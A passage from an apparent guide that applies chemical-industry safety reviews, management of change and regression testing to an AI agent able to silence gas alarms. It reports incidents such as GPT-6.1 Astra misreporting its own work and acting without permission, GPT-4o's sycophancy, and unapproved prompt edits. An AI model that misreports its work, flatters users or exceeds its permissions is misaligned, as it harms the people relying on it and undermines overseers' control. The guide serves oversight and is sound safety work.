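The chair should schedule the review only once the evidence file is complete and the tests have covered the exact version that will go live. Otherwise the reviewers would be approving work that has only been promised. For the maintenance agent, sensible reviewers would be a control-room supervisor, a detector technician, a process safety engineer and a software engineer who did not work on the agent. The project leader answers questions but has no vote. The plant manager decides, and records the reasons for overruling any reviewer's objection.

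Approval with conditions needs the most care, because people forget conditions once the agent is running. Each condition should have a named owner, a deadline and a consequence for missing it, such as the agent's password expiring. A condition is suitable only for a gap that cannot hurt anyone while it stays open.

### The evidence file

The table shows what the file for the maintenance agent could contain. All the details are illustrative.

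| Item | What the file contains | What the reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | The agent diagnoses detector faults, writes work orders and requests suppression for up to two hours | No task in the trial logs falls outside this description |
| Permissions | A list taken from the live systems | The account cannot change the timer or accept its own work orders |
| Hazard analysis | The STPA of every command, the HAZOP of the sensor query and the FMEA table | The analysis is complete enough |
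| Safeguards and test results | The rule check missed 20 of 400 dangerous requests; the timer restored the alarm in 50 of 50 trials | The tests used the version that will go live |
| Fallback and stop procedure | The plant manager or a deputy disables the agent's account, and technicians take over its work | Somebody has tried it on a night shift |
| Owner | The maintenance manager, by name | The owner can stop the agent without asking anyone |
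| Open actions | Three, each with a name and a date | None concerns a failure of severity 9 or 10 |

Test results should include the number of trials. A timer that fails about 6% of the time could still succeed in fifty trials out of fifty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

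The stop procedure in this file should fail the review. Suppose a reviewer asks the deputy to try it. The deputy disables the account and the agent stops within seconds, but the three alarms it had already silenced stay silent, one of them for another 110 minutes. A manager would use this procedure when the agent seemed to be silencing the wrong alarms, so the stop control has to restore every alarm the agent has silenced. This may cause a false alarm while a technician is applying test gas, but that is a minor drawback.

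A condition such as "fix within 30 days" would leave the plant without a proper stop procedure for a month. The reviewers should reject the design, or approve a smaller one in which the agent writes work orders and has no access to the alarm system.

AI developers are considering similar files for much larger decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which argues from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. A safety case is easier to make for the chlorine plant's agent because it has only a few commands.

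### Is the hazard analysis complete enough?

Nobody can prove that a hazard analysis is complete, but reviewers can look for signs that it isn't.

Reviewers can start by checking that each loss traces to a hazard, each hazard to unsafe control actions, each of those to a constraint, and each constraint to a safeguard and a test. The maintenance agent's design has a gap between one constraint and its safeguard. The agent must end a suppression when the detector passes its test, but the timer only enforces the two-hour limit. Reviewers can also trace backwards from each safeguard. A safeguard that doesn't trace back to a hazard may be unnecessary, or it may protect against something that nobody wrote down.

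The reviewers next check that the analysis covers every command. The control structure contains eight commands: three from the agent (suppress an alarm, end a suppression, write a work order), three from the technician (accept an order, reject an order, cancel a suppression) and two from the manager (set the rules, switch off the agent). Checking each command against the four types of unsafe control action gives 32 cells. A team that analysed only the suppression command would have missed the fault in the stop procedure, which belongs in one of the other cells because switching off the agent is dangerous while alarms it silenced are still silent.

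In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built this count into a tool that uses language models to draft an STPA. An ordinary program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply. Other checks flag untestable words such as "adequate" and "timely". If errors remain, the tool will not export the final report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding it.

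An analysis can be incomplete even when every cell in the grid is filled. In one of the team's runs, eight of the model's answers were cut off, and the tool recorded those cells as "not applicable". Anyone who only counted filled cells would have thought the analysis was complete. Reviewers should read the "not applicable" entries first. They should also compare the diagram with the permissions in the live system, because the grid has no cells for a command that is missing from the diagram.

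Independent challenge gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose the project team found 20 unsafe control actions, and an engineer who had not seen the list found 15, of which 12 were the same. Biologists estimate fish populations from this kind of overlap:

total ≈ 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

The two lists contain 23 different entries, so about two remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the analysts worked independently and that every entry was equally easy to find. If some entries are hard for everyone to find, the true total is higher. Although a large overlap between the lists is therefore only mildly reassuring, a small one is a clear reason to send the analysis back.

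Finally, the reviewers can take past incidents, at the plant or with other people's agents, and check whether the analysis includes each one. The hospital teams that left omitted doses out of their FMEA would have failed this check. The check works best if the reviewers choose incidents that the project team has not studied.

### Language models as analysts

All this takes time, and people often complain about the cost of hazard analysis. A language model can draft an analysis in minutes. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that some vendors and consultants claim AI reduces the effort of safety certification by 60 to 80%.

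*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tests how good such drafts are, using 3,000 real hazard cases collected from car projects, 1,000 of which were given to nine language models. In every case, the car malfunctions by producing drive force that nobody asked for, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby vary. The model first describes the hazardous event, the harm and the people at risk, then rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard, converts the three ratings into a risk class, from QM (ordinary quality management is enough) through A, B and C to D, the strictest. Certified safety engineers produced the reference answers.

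Given three worked examples, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. The best score for the chain of causes behind the event was 0.2. The best score for the risk class was 0.261 on macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally and equals 1 for perfect answers. A few fixed rules based on speed, distance and weather scored 0.171, which beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

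Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous kind of error more common. They put 41.0% of the cases in classes A to C into QM, which would remove the special safety requirements, compared with 14.9% without written reasoning. The models also rated some cases too high. In one, a car was already slowing down and a vulnerable road user was crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers chose class B because they judged that the driver could probably avoid a collision, but the model assigned class D.

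The benchmark covers a single malfunction, and stronger models have since replaced at least one of the nine tested, GPT-5.5. Some of the low scores may also be unfair. Wu and colleagues criticise one answer for leaving out that the road ran downhill, though there is no slope in the scenario printed beside it. Still, the pattern suggests a reasonable division of labour for the chlorine plant, where a model can suggest who might be hurt while people decide how bad it would be and whether a technician could restore an alarm in time.

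An analysis tool built on a language model can also fail, so Tetteh and colleagues ran STPA on their own tool. They found hazards such as unlogged model calls, reports sent out with unresolved errors, and system descriptions altered to steer the analysis. From these they derived eight rules for governing such tools, including fixed model versions and a log of every call. They then had the tool analyse itself and searched the results for keywords matching each rule. It recovered all eight rules with two strong Claude models and three with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Of 21 rules about the quality of the analysis, it recovered 18 with the Claude models and 12 with the GPT models.

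The team concludes that the model's ability limits recovery, but the prompt in both runs contained the rules the tool was supposed to recover, so a stronger model may have just repeated them more faithfully. The best evidence against mere repetition is that the same prompt produced almost no matches when the tool analysed an emergency braking system. The weaker pair also matched six of the eight rules in one run with no rules in the prompt, although the average across three such runs was 4.7. The team also reports that an earlier result, in which only the full set of rules led to full recovery, disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled conditions. The most practical result for reviewers is that the number of unsafe control actions listed depends heavily on the model. On three conventional systems, models from five suppliers listed between 45 and 183 per system on average. The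 file should therefore name the model that drafted the analysis, as well as the one that runs the agent.

Even a good model-written draft could make the final hazard analysis worse if it narrows what people look for. Siddique calls this the competence shadow and describes four ways it could arise. The draft's categories shape what counts as a hazard. Engineers spend their time checking the draft instead of searching beyond it. They doubt hazards they found that the model didn't list. Managers shorten the schedule because they saw the draft produced in minutes. For a robot that cares for elderly people, a draft might list many collisions and mechanical faults but omit what happens when a person with dementia misunderstands the robot.

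If one person reviews a draft, Siddique's formula for the share of hazards found comes to

share found = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*

where *a* is the share that the model finds, *h* is the share that the person would find alone, and *s* is how much of the person's ability survives reading the draft. Siddique supposes that the model finds 65% and the person 85%. The four effects leave 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of the person's ability, which multiply to about 10%. The result is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 68%, which is worse than the person working without AI.

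The argument depends almost entirely on *s*, which nobody has measured in safety work, and Siddique states that the values are only illustrative. If reading the draft did no harm, *s* would be 1 and the same formula would give 95%. Siddique's comparison with other arrangements is also uneven, because the 88% given for people and the model working separately and then combining their lists assumes three people. Three people reviewing a draft would find 73% by Siddique's formula. Siddique also says the model would have to find 74% of the hazards for a single reviewer to do at least as well with it as without it, but the correct figure is about 84%.

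The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI help worsened performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The remedy takes little extra effort. People write their own list first and then ask the model what they missed, an order that Siddique puts at 90%. The plant still has to pay for the first list, so using the model this way only partly resolves the complaint about cost. It saves time on filling in tables, checking the 32 cells and finding constraints without tests. Reviewers can ask for the dated first list, since the finished table doesn't show which order the team followed.

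### Who is responsible

A file can pass every check item by item even though nobody has considered whether the whole system is safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

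With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gaps were only 1 and 5 points. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing one agent alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave, and a plant that wants to run several needs test results for the group.

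The researchers tried many remedies. The table shows how much some of them raised the share of sepsis cases caught compared with the ordinary team, after adjusting for the model.

| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety specification and safety lead | 31.8 |
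| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

Only the lead and the document together worked reliably on both programming tasks, and even that combination closed just part of the gap for one model on the news task. Each alone helped with some models but not others. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to think about the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help either.

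Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A language model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the assembled program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but explained the difference on the news task much less clearly. The safety lead made all three behaviours more common, while the document did not and seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious.

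All the models were Claude models, and the target was to match a single agent, which does not establish safety. The study also cannot show how a panel of human reviewers behaves, although the idea of diffused responsibility came from research on people. It does suggest what to look for under "owner" in the evidence file. The safety lead in the experiment had a clear duty to the whole system and the authority to change any file, whoever had written it. An owner who has to ask the software department before changing the alarm tool has that duty but lacks the authority to carry it out.

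### A release gate that held

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. In internal tests, however, it was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had or hadn't done and at asking permission before going ahead, and it sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

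At the chlorine plant, an agent that exceeds its permission might silence an alarm before a technician arrives. Dishonest reporting could be worse for a review, because part of the evidence is the agent's own account of its work. Reviewers should compare a sample of that account with the alarm system's records, which the agent cannot edit.

The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes obey its own gate at a real commercial cost, since a more capable model was nearly ready to sell. It doesn't show how often the gate passes a model that it should stop. Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) had reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Outsiders have little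 way to judge an approval without the evidence behind it.

A review at release also comes too late to prevent harm during testing. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) mentions separate incidents in which OpenAI's agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways the company had not intended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and further safeguards for public use. Similarly, the chlorine plant needs a pre-startup review for any trial that can silence a real alarm, even if the engineers call it a test, but not for a trial on recorded faults.

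## Controlling changes to models, prompts and tools

A pre-startup review approves only one version of the maintenance agent. If an engineer later rewrites a sentence in its instructions, or the supplier replaces the model, the plant is running a version that nobody has approved. Largely because of one badly designed pipe, the chemical industry learned to describe, assess, authorise, test and record each proposed change before it takes effect. This procedure is called management of change.

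### The Flixborough explosion

In March 1974, one of the six large reactors at the Nypro chemical works in Flixborough, England, had a crack. The reactors stood in a row, and hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through them under pressure. The managers decided to remove the cracked reactor and connect the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe so that production could restart within days.

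According to the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the official inquiry, the only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. The engineers who made the pipe checked that it could carry the flow, and that a straight pipe of that kind could hold the pressure. But the two openings were at different heights, so the pipe needed bends, and the pressure inside it put a sideways force on the flexible joints at each end. Nobody calculated whether the joints could take that force or consulted the manufacturer's guide, which made clear that such an arrangement was unsafe without proper support.

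The welding was sound, and a leak test slightly above working pressure found nothing wrong. The plant ran for almost two months. On 1 June, after a short shutdown, the pipe gave way and the escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the joints were likely to fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar and the safety valve opened at 11, so the valve could not protect them. A strength test above the valve's setting would almost certainly have broken the assembly before it did any harm, but nobody ran one. It is less certain what raised the pressure that day. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes a later theory that water mixed with the hot cyclohexane and suddenly vaporised.

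The inquiry found no sign that anyone had knowingly taken a risk. The works engineer had left and the company had not yet replaced him. Nobody was in charge of the whole modification, and the people who planned it considered it routine plumbing. The crack came from an earlier improvisation, in which staff sprayed the reactor with cooling water to dilute a small leak, and nitrates in the water attacked the steel. The inquiry recommended that companies design, build and test every modification to the same standard as the original plant.

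### The US rule and its exemption

Management of change became a legal duty in the United States with OSHA's *Final Rule on Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1992). (OSHA is the federal regulator of workplace safety.) The duty is in paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.119, and the current text is in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. Before changing a chemical, a technology, a piece of equipment or a procedure, a company must address:

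- the technical basis for the change;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any changes it requires to operating procedures;
- the time period it needs;
- who has to authorise it.

The company must also update its safety information and procedures, and must inform and train the people whose work will be affected before the change takes effect. The rule does not mention AI agents, but it requires companies to maintain alarms, so altering an agent that can silence them would plausibly count as a change at any plant the rule covers.

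The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Without this exemption, a plant would need a hazard review every time it replaced a worn gasket. The exemption is safe only if the specification covers everything that matters about the part.

### The procedure, step by step

The rule specifies what a company must consider but leaves the procedure up to the company. AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change* recommends having different people request, review and approve a change. *Management of Change* (2017), an inspectors' guide published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds conditions for temporary changes.

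Suppose the chlorine plant's calibration equipment breaks. Until a replacement arrives, repairing a detector takes three hours instead of 90 minutes, so a technician wants to raise the limit on alarm suppression from two hours to four.

1. Request: the technician describes the change, the reason for it and how long it should last, here 30 days.
2. Classification: an engineer decides whether it is a replacement in kind and, if not, how much review it needs. This change weakens a safeguard, so it gets a full review.
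3. Hazard review: people other than the technician return to the STPA. They notice that a four-hour suppression can run past a shift change, leaving the new operators unaware that an alarm is off. They add a condition that the timer must restore every alarm when the shift changes.
4. Authorisation: the plant manager, who did not take part in the review, approves the amended version.
5. Test: engineers check on a copy of the alarm system that the timer restores alarms after four hours and at the shift change.
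6. Notice: operators and technicians on every shift hear about the new limit before it takes effect.
7. Documents: the engineers update the agent's instructions, the operating procedure and the hazard analysis.
8. Time limit: the new setting expires by itself after 30 days. An extension needs fresh approval, and after a fixed number of extensions the plant must either restore the old limit or treat the change as permanent.
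9. Close-out: somebody checks that the old limit is back and that no task from the earlier steps is still open.

Closing out a temporary change takes more work with an agent than with a pipe, because the agent may have stored information from it. During the 30 days, for example, the agent may have saved a note that detector repairs take three hours. Restoring the timer does not delete the note, so the agent could keep requesting longer suppressions than it needs. The engineers should search its memory for anything it learned from the temporary arrangement.

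### What the baseline must record

Nobody can review or undo a change to an agent without knowing what was there before. The baseline is the recorded and approved version of everything that determines the agent's behaviour. For the maintenance agent, it would contain the following.

| Item | What to record | A change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, exact version, and settings such as how long it may reason | The supplier sends some requests to another model |
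| Instructions | The full text | Somebody corrects a sentence directly in the live system |
| Tools | The version of each tool and the description that the model reads | The software department rewrites a description |
| Permissions | A list taken from the live systems | An administrator adds the agent's account to a group with wider access |
| Memory | The rules on what the agent may store, with a dated copy of its notes | A technician's casual remark becomes a note |
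| Retrieved documents | Each manual and its edition | A supplier puts a new edition at the same address |
| Safeguards | The settings of the rule check, the second model and the timer | Somebody lengthens the timer for a test and leaves it |
| Control program | Its version, and how it shortens long texts | An update discards older text sooner |

A program can check much of this automatically. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a registry for banks' agents that stores a hash of the approved instructions. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one letter gives a different code. Every time the agent runs, the registry compares the hash of the live instructions with the stored one. If they differ, it raises an alert and suspends the agent.

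The model is harder to identify, because a model other than the one named may answer a request. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reports that Anthropic re-routes cybersecurity requests from Claude Opus 5.5 to the weaker Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. If the supplier reports which model answered, the plant should log it for each task, along with the model it ordered.

Memory and documents change too often for anyone to approve each addition. The Joint Research Centre exempts control settings that move within a predefined range, such as a temperature that may vary by a few degrees. Similarly, the plant could let the agent store notes about repair dates without review, but treat any change to the rules on what it may store as a change to the agent. Agents that rewrite their own instructions need further controls, which a later section covers.

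### Why a new model is never a replacement in kind

A specification for a gasket can cover nearly everything that matters by giving its material, size and pressure rating. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a language model. Benchmark scores come closest, but they only measure performance on a limited set of tasks. The specification for the pipe at Flixborough was also incomplete. The pipe met the requirements for flow and pressure but failed because of a sideways force that nobody had thought to include.

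OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model had improved on "laziness" but become worse at honesty and at asking permission. A plant whose specification required only that the agent finish its tasks would have accepted the model as a replacement in kind.

A plant could write a fuller specification, with hundreds of tests for honesty, obedience and everything else in its hazard analysis. That would be worth doing, but running those tests is a large part of the review that the exemption would let the plant skip. Reviewing each new model need not take up all the engineers' time, even though suppliers release models often. Denying a model the exemption only means that somebody must classify it, and the review can be shorter for an agent that cannot touch the alarms.

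Some changes to an agent are replacements in kind, such as restoring an identical copy of the control program on an identical server or renewing an expired password with the same permissions.

### Steps that failed at AI companies

AI companies have published accounts of several changes that went wrong. These accounts are self-reported and cover only failures that users noticed, but they are detailed enough to show which steps failed.

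In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, reproduced by IT-Online, somebody had changed Grok's instructions on 14 May to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that whoever made the change had circumvented xAI's existing review process. Authorisation failed because the live system accepted instructions that nobody had approved. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for another episode that February.

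xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, monitor its answers around the clock, and add checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. Publication and monitoring help people notice a bad change after it has happened, and only the added checks could prevent one. The hash comparison would be one such check, provided that the people who can edit the instructions cannot also replace the approved hash.

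A month earlier, OpenAI did review a change but wrongly approved it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the change, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

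The hazard review was inadequate because OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it among its release checks. Authorisation failed next. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the scores were good and a small group of users liked it. OpenAI also gave no notice of the change, which it expected to be subtle. Afterwards, the company concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It had used its tests for deception mainly to track progress, but now promised that such problems could block a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra 16 months later, which suggests that it carried out at least this part of its close-out.

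Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, shows how classification can fail. Three faults in the systems that run the models had made Claude's answers worse, and users complained. One fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the system distributed requests, and the share of misdirected requests rose to 16% in the worst hour. Complaints jumped the same day, but the company did not immediately connect them with such an ordinary change.

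Another fault appeared in August, when engineers removed a workaround. They had added it in December 2024 because the system sometimes dropped the most likely next word. They removed it after repairing what they believed to be the cause, but it had also been masking a deeper bug. Removing a temporary fix therefore needs its own hazard review. This bug and the third fault affected only servers with one type of chip, so moving an identical model to different, untested hardware is not a replacement in kind.

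Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company promised more sensitive tests, but something similar happened in 2026 with its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April that made the agent worse although the underlying models stayed the same:

- Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster, and users found it less intelligent.
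- They had the program delete the agent's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it was doing things.
- They added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more.

Weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the last change. After complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. The bug in the second change had passed several code reviews and automated tests, because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle and an unrelated experiment hid it from staff. In both cases the test step failed, at a company with far more testing capacity than a chlorine plant. A plant that makes a similar change should assume that its tests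 will miss small declines. The next section explains how large a test has to be to detect them.

### A change matrix for the maintenance agent

AWS's *Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, warns against a full review of every change, though the Claude Code case might seem to justify one. If the process is too heavy, teams bypass it for urgent changes and use an informal process that leaves no records. AWS recommends classifying each change by its technical scope (such as a prompt, a tool or a model) and by its effect on the business, which can range from no effect to an effect on legal compliance. The two together determine how much approval, documentation and testing the change needs.

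The table applies this idea to the maintenance agent, with safety in place of business impact. Its entries are illustrative.

| Change | Possible effect on safety | Review and tests | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical server for the control program | None | None beyond comparing hashes | Duty engineer, who logs it |
| Wording fix in the instructions | Usually none, but the model may read the sentence differently | A second engineer reads it; standard test set | Agent's owner |
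| New manual in the document search | Wrong repair advice, or a planted instruction | Check of source and edition; test tasks for that equipment | Agent's owner |
| New read-only tool | Misleading data behind an alarm request | HAZOP of the new tool call; standard test set | Agent's owner and a process safety engineer |
| Longer suppression limit | An alarm stays off too long | STPA of the command; timer trials | Plant manager |
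| New model version | Any behaviour may change | Review of all hazard analyses and scores; full comparison with the old version; trial without the alarm tool | Plant manager |
| New tool that changes detectors' alarm settings | The agent can weaken a safeguard in a new way | New hazard analysis and a new pre-startup review | Plant manager, after the review panel has reported |

Even the wording fix goes through the standard test set, because one sentence made Claude Code worse. If the tests run automatically, this might take the engineers only an hour, so they would have no reason to avoid it.

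The matrix would let an engineer make ten small changes in a month, each with a light review, and end up with a very different agent. The GPT-4o update shows that changes can look good separately and still do harm together. The plant should therefore test the combined version before release and repeat the full review after a set number of small changes. Ten would be a reasonable start, though nobody has evidence for the right number.

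### Changes nobody requested

All these steps begin with a request, but an agent can change without one. A supplier may update the model, the owner of a tool may rewrite its description, or a detector manufacturer may revise a manual. The plant can also change. The Joint Research Centre counts staff cuts as changes that can affect safety, and says companies often overlook them. If the chlorine plant lets two technicians go, it may break the STPA constraint on keeping enough staff to work without the agent, even though every item in the baseline is the same.

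For such slow drift, AWS recommends reviewing the agent periodically, for example every quarter, to check whether it still suits the company's processes. AWS also recommends keeping a list that links each agent to the processes it serves, so that the agent's owner receives a notice when a process changes. This approach works for changes in staffing and procedures, but it is too slow for a model that changes overnight.

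Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a much stricter policy for models. Their system regularly checks which version the supplier's service is running. If the version has changed, the system immediately suspends the agent, discards the records of its normal behaviour, and reinstates it only after it passes the validation tests again. Agents in the two higher-risk classes cannot get a waiver. The policy is this strict partly because their monitoring compares an agent's written reasoning with samples from validation, and samples from the old model are not a valid comparison for the new one.

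The policy prevents people under pressure to restart from skipping the tests. At Flixborough, a rule like this would have kept the plant shut until somebody had tested the pipe. But the evidence for the policy is thin. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj ran a simulation that used 17 invented agents and artificial data in place of a language model, and it did not include a model update. They also do not estimate the cost of suspension. If a bank ran all its agents on one supplier's model, a single update would stop them all on the same day, creating intense pressure for the kind of informal workaround that AWS describes.

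Checking the version number would also have missed most of the failures above. Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026 made Claude worse while the model names stayed the same. To catch such changes, the plant could give the agent the same few dozen test tasks every morning and compare the results with earlier ones.

The best policy for the maintenance agent is probably a mixture of the strict policy where an error could injure somebody and AWS's proportional approach everywhere else. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version, the plant can keep using the approved one while it tests the next, without suspending anything. If the model changes without warning, a program should immediately withdraw the agent's access to the alarm system and restore any alarm it has silenced. The agent can keep writing work orders, since technicians check them, but the plant should retest soon even for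 this advisory work. The headline of Murphy (2026), *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, suggests that retesting is now common advice.

### Emergency changes and rollback

Sometimes a change cannot wait for review. If the agent starts silencing the wrong alarms at three in the morning, the shift supervisor has to act at once. The Joint Research Centre wants the procedure to include special provisions for such cases, so that people do not have to improvise during the emergency.

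The plant can prepare a short list of emergency changes that only reduce what the agent can do: stop it and restore its alarms, withdraw a permission, or return to the last approved baseline. The supervisor may make any of these changes alone but must record it, and the usual reviewers examine it the next day. Rewriting the instructions should not be on the list, because nobody can test the new text in time. OpenAI did rewrite GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday began a full return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. That edit was a sensible stopgap for a chatbot with no single permission to withdraw, but the plant can withdraw a permission, which is faster and more certain.

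Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, works only if the plant restores the parts of the baseline that belong together. Engineers often adjust instructions to suit a particular model. Anthropic, for example, introduced its word limits because Opus 4.7 was verbose, but they also reduced the quality of Opus 4.6. If the plant restores an old model but keeps the new instructions, it creates a combination that nobody has tested. Notes written by the faulty version will also stay in memory unless the engineers restore the dated copy. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the plant cannot restore it, so the technicians must be ready to work without the agent.

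Tasks in progress complicate any switch between versions. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated a research system whose agents work for long periods. Anthropic ran the old and new versions side by side and moved work across gradually, so that the update did not interrupt agents mid-task. At the chlorine plant, two versions with access to the same alarms could silence both detectors in one area, just as two copies of the agent could. The engineers should therefore restore every silenced alarm before the switch and give only one version access to the alarm tool. They should also practise the rollback with a few alarms silenced and a few tasks half finished.

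## Testing a changed agent against the old one

Suppose the supplier of the chlorine plant's model releases a new version, and an engineer tries the maintenance agent with it on a recorded detector fault. The agent diagnoses the fault correctly and writes a good work order. If the old version succeeds nine times in ten and the new one only eight times in ten, the new one would still pass a single test 80% of the time. One pass is therefore almost no evidence that the new version is as good as the old. (All figures for the plant in this section are illustrative.)

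Scores on large test sets vary too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, changing nothing between runs. The score for the whole set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Scores still varied when temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, was zero. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different approaches. A new version that scores three points lower than the old one may therefore be no worse.

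Repeating the test helps only if the engineers count every run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results, which is tempting when a team wants to release a change.

### Three verdicts

Before testing, the engineers need to state how large a fall in the success rate would matter, such as ten percentage points. A fall larger than this margin counts as a regression. They also limit the probability of two errors: a false alarm, which rejects a version that is no worse than the old one, and a missed regression, which accepts a version whose success rate has fallen by the whole margin.

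The verdict should be "not enough evidence" unless there are enough runs to keep both errors within their limits, in which case it is pass or fail. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a testing tool built around these three verdicts. In one example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 79% to 96%, so the true rate could be above or below the requirement. If it succeeds in 180 of 200, the observed rate is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 85% to 93% and the agent narrowly passes.

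Finding no significant fall in an agent's success rate doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one, though people often treat it as a pass. With 20 runs of each version and a 5% limit on false alarms, a test would miss a fall from 90% to 80% about three times in four. Bhardwaj's tool refers inconclusive results to a person. For an agent that can silence gas alarms, it is safer to keep the old version until more runs give a conclusive result.

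Bhardwaj also weakens the test by having the tool report a regression only if the *observed* fall is at least as large as the margin. When the true fall is exactly ten points, chance makes the observed fall smaller than that about half the time, so the tool would miss about half of these regressions. It would be better to use the margin only to plan the number of runs, not to decide the verdict.

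### How many runs

When the engineers have to measure both versions, the number of runs each version needs is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* is the old success rate and *q* is the lower rate the engineers want the test to detect. The constants come from the normal curve and correspond to 5% false alarms and 10% missed regressions. The terms in square brackets measure how much each version's results vary by chance. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the calculation is 8.56 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 214 runs of each version.

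If the plant knows the old success rate well enough to treat it as fixed, only the new version's results vary. The number of runs needed is then (1.645 × √0.09 + 1.282 × √0.16)² / 0.01, or about 100. The table gives approximate numbers of runs for other falls from 90%.

| New success rate | Runs of the new version, fixed baseline | Runs of each version, both measured |
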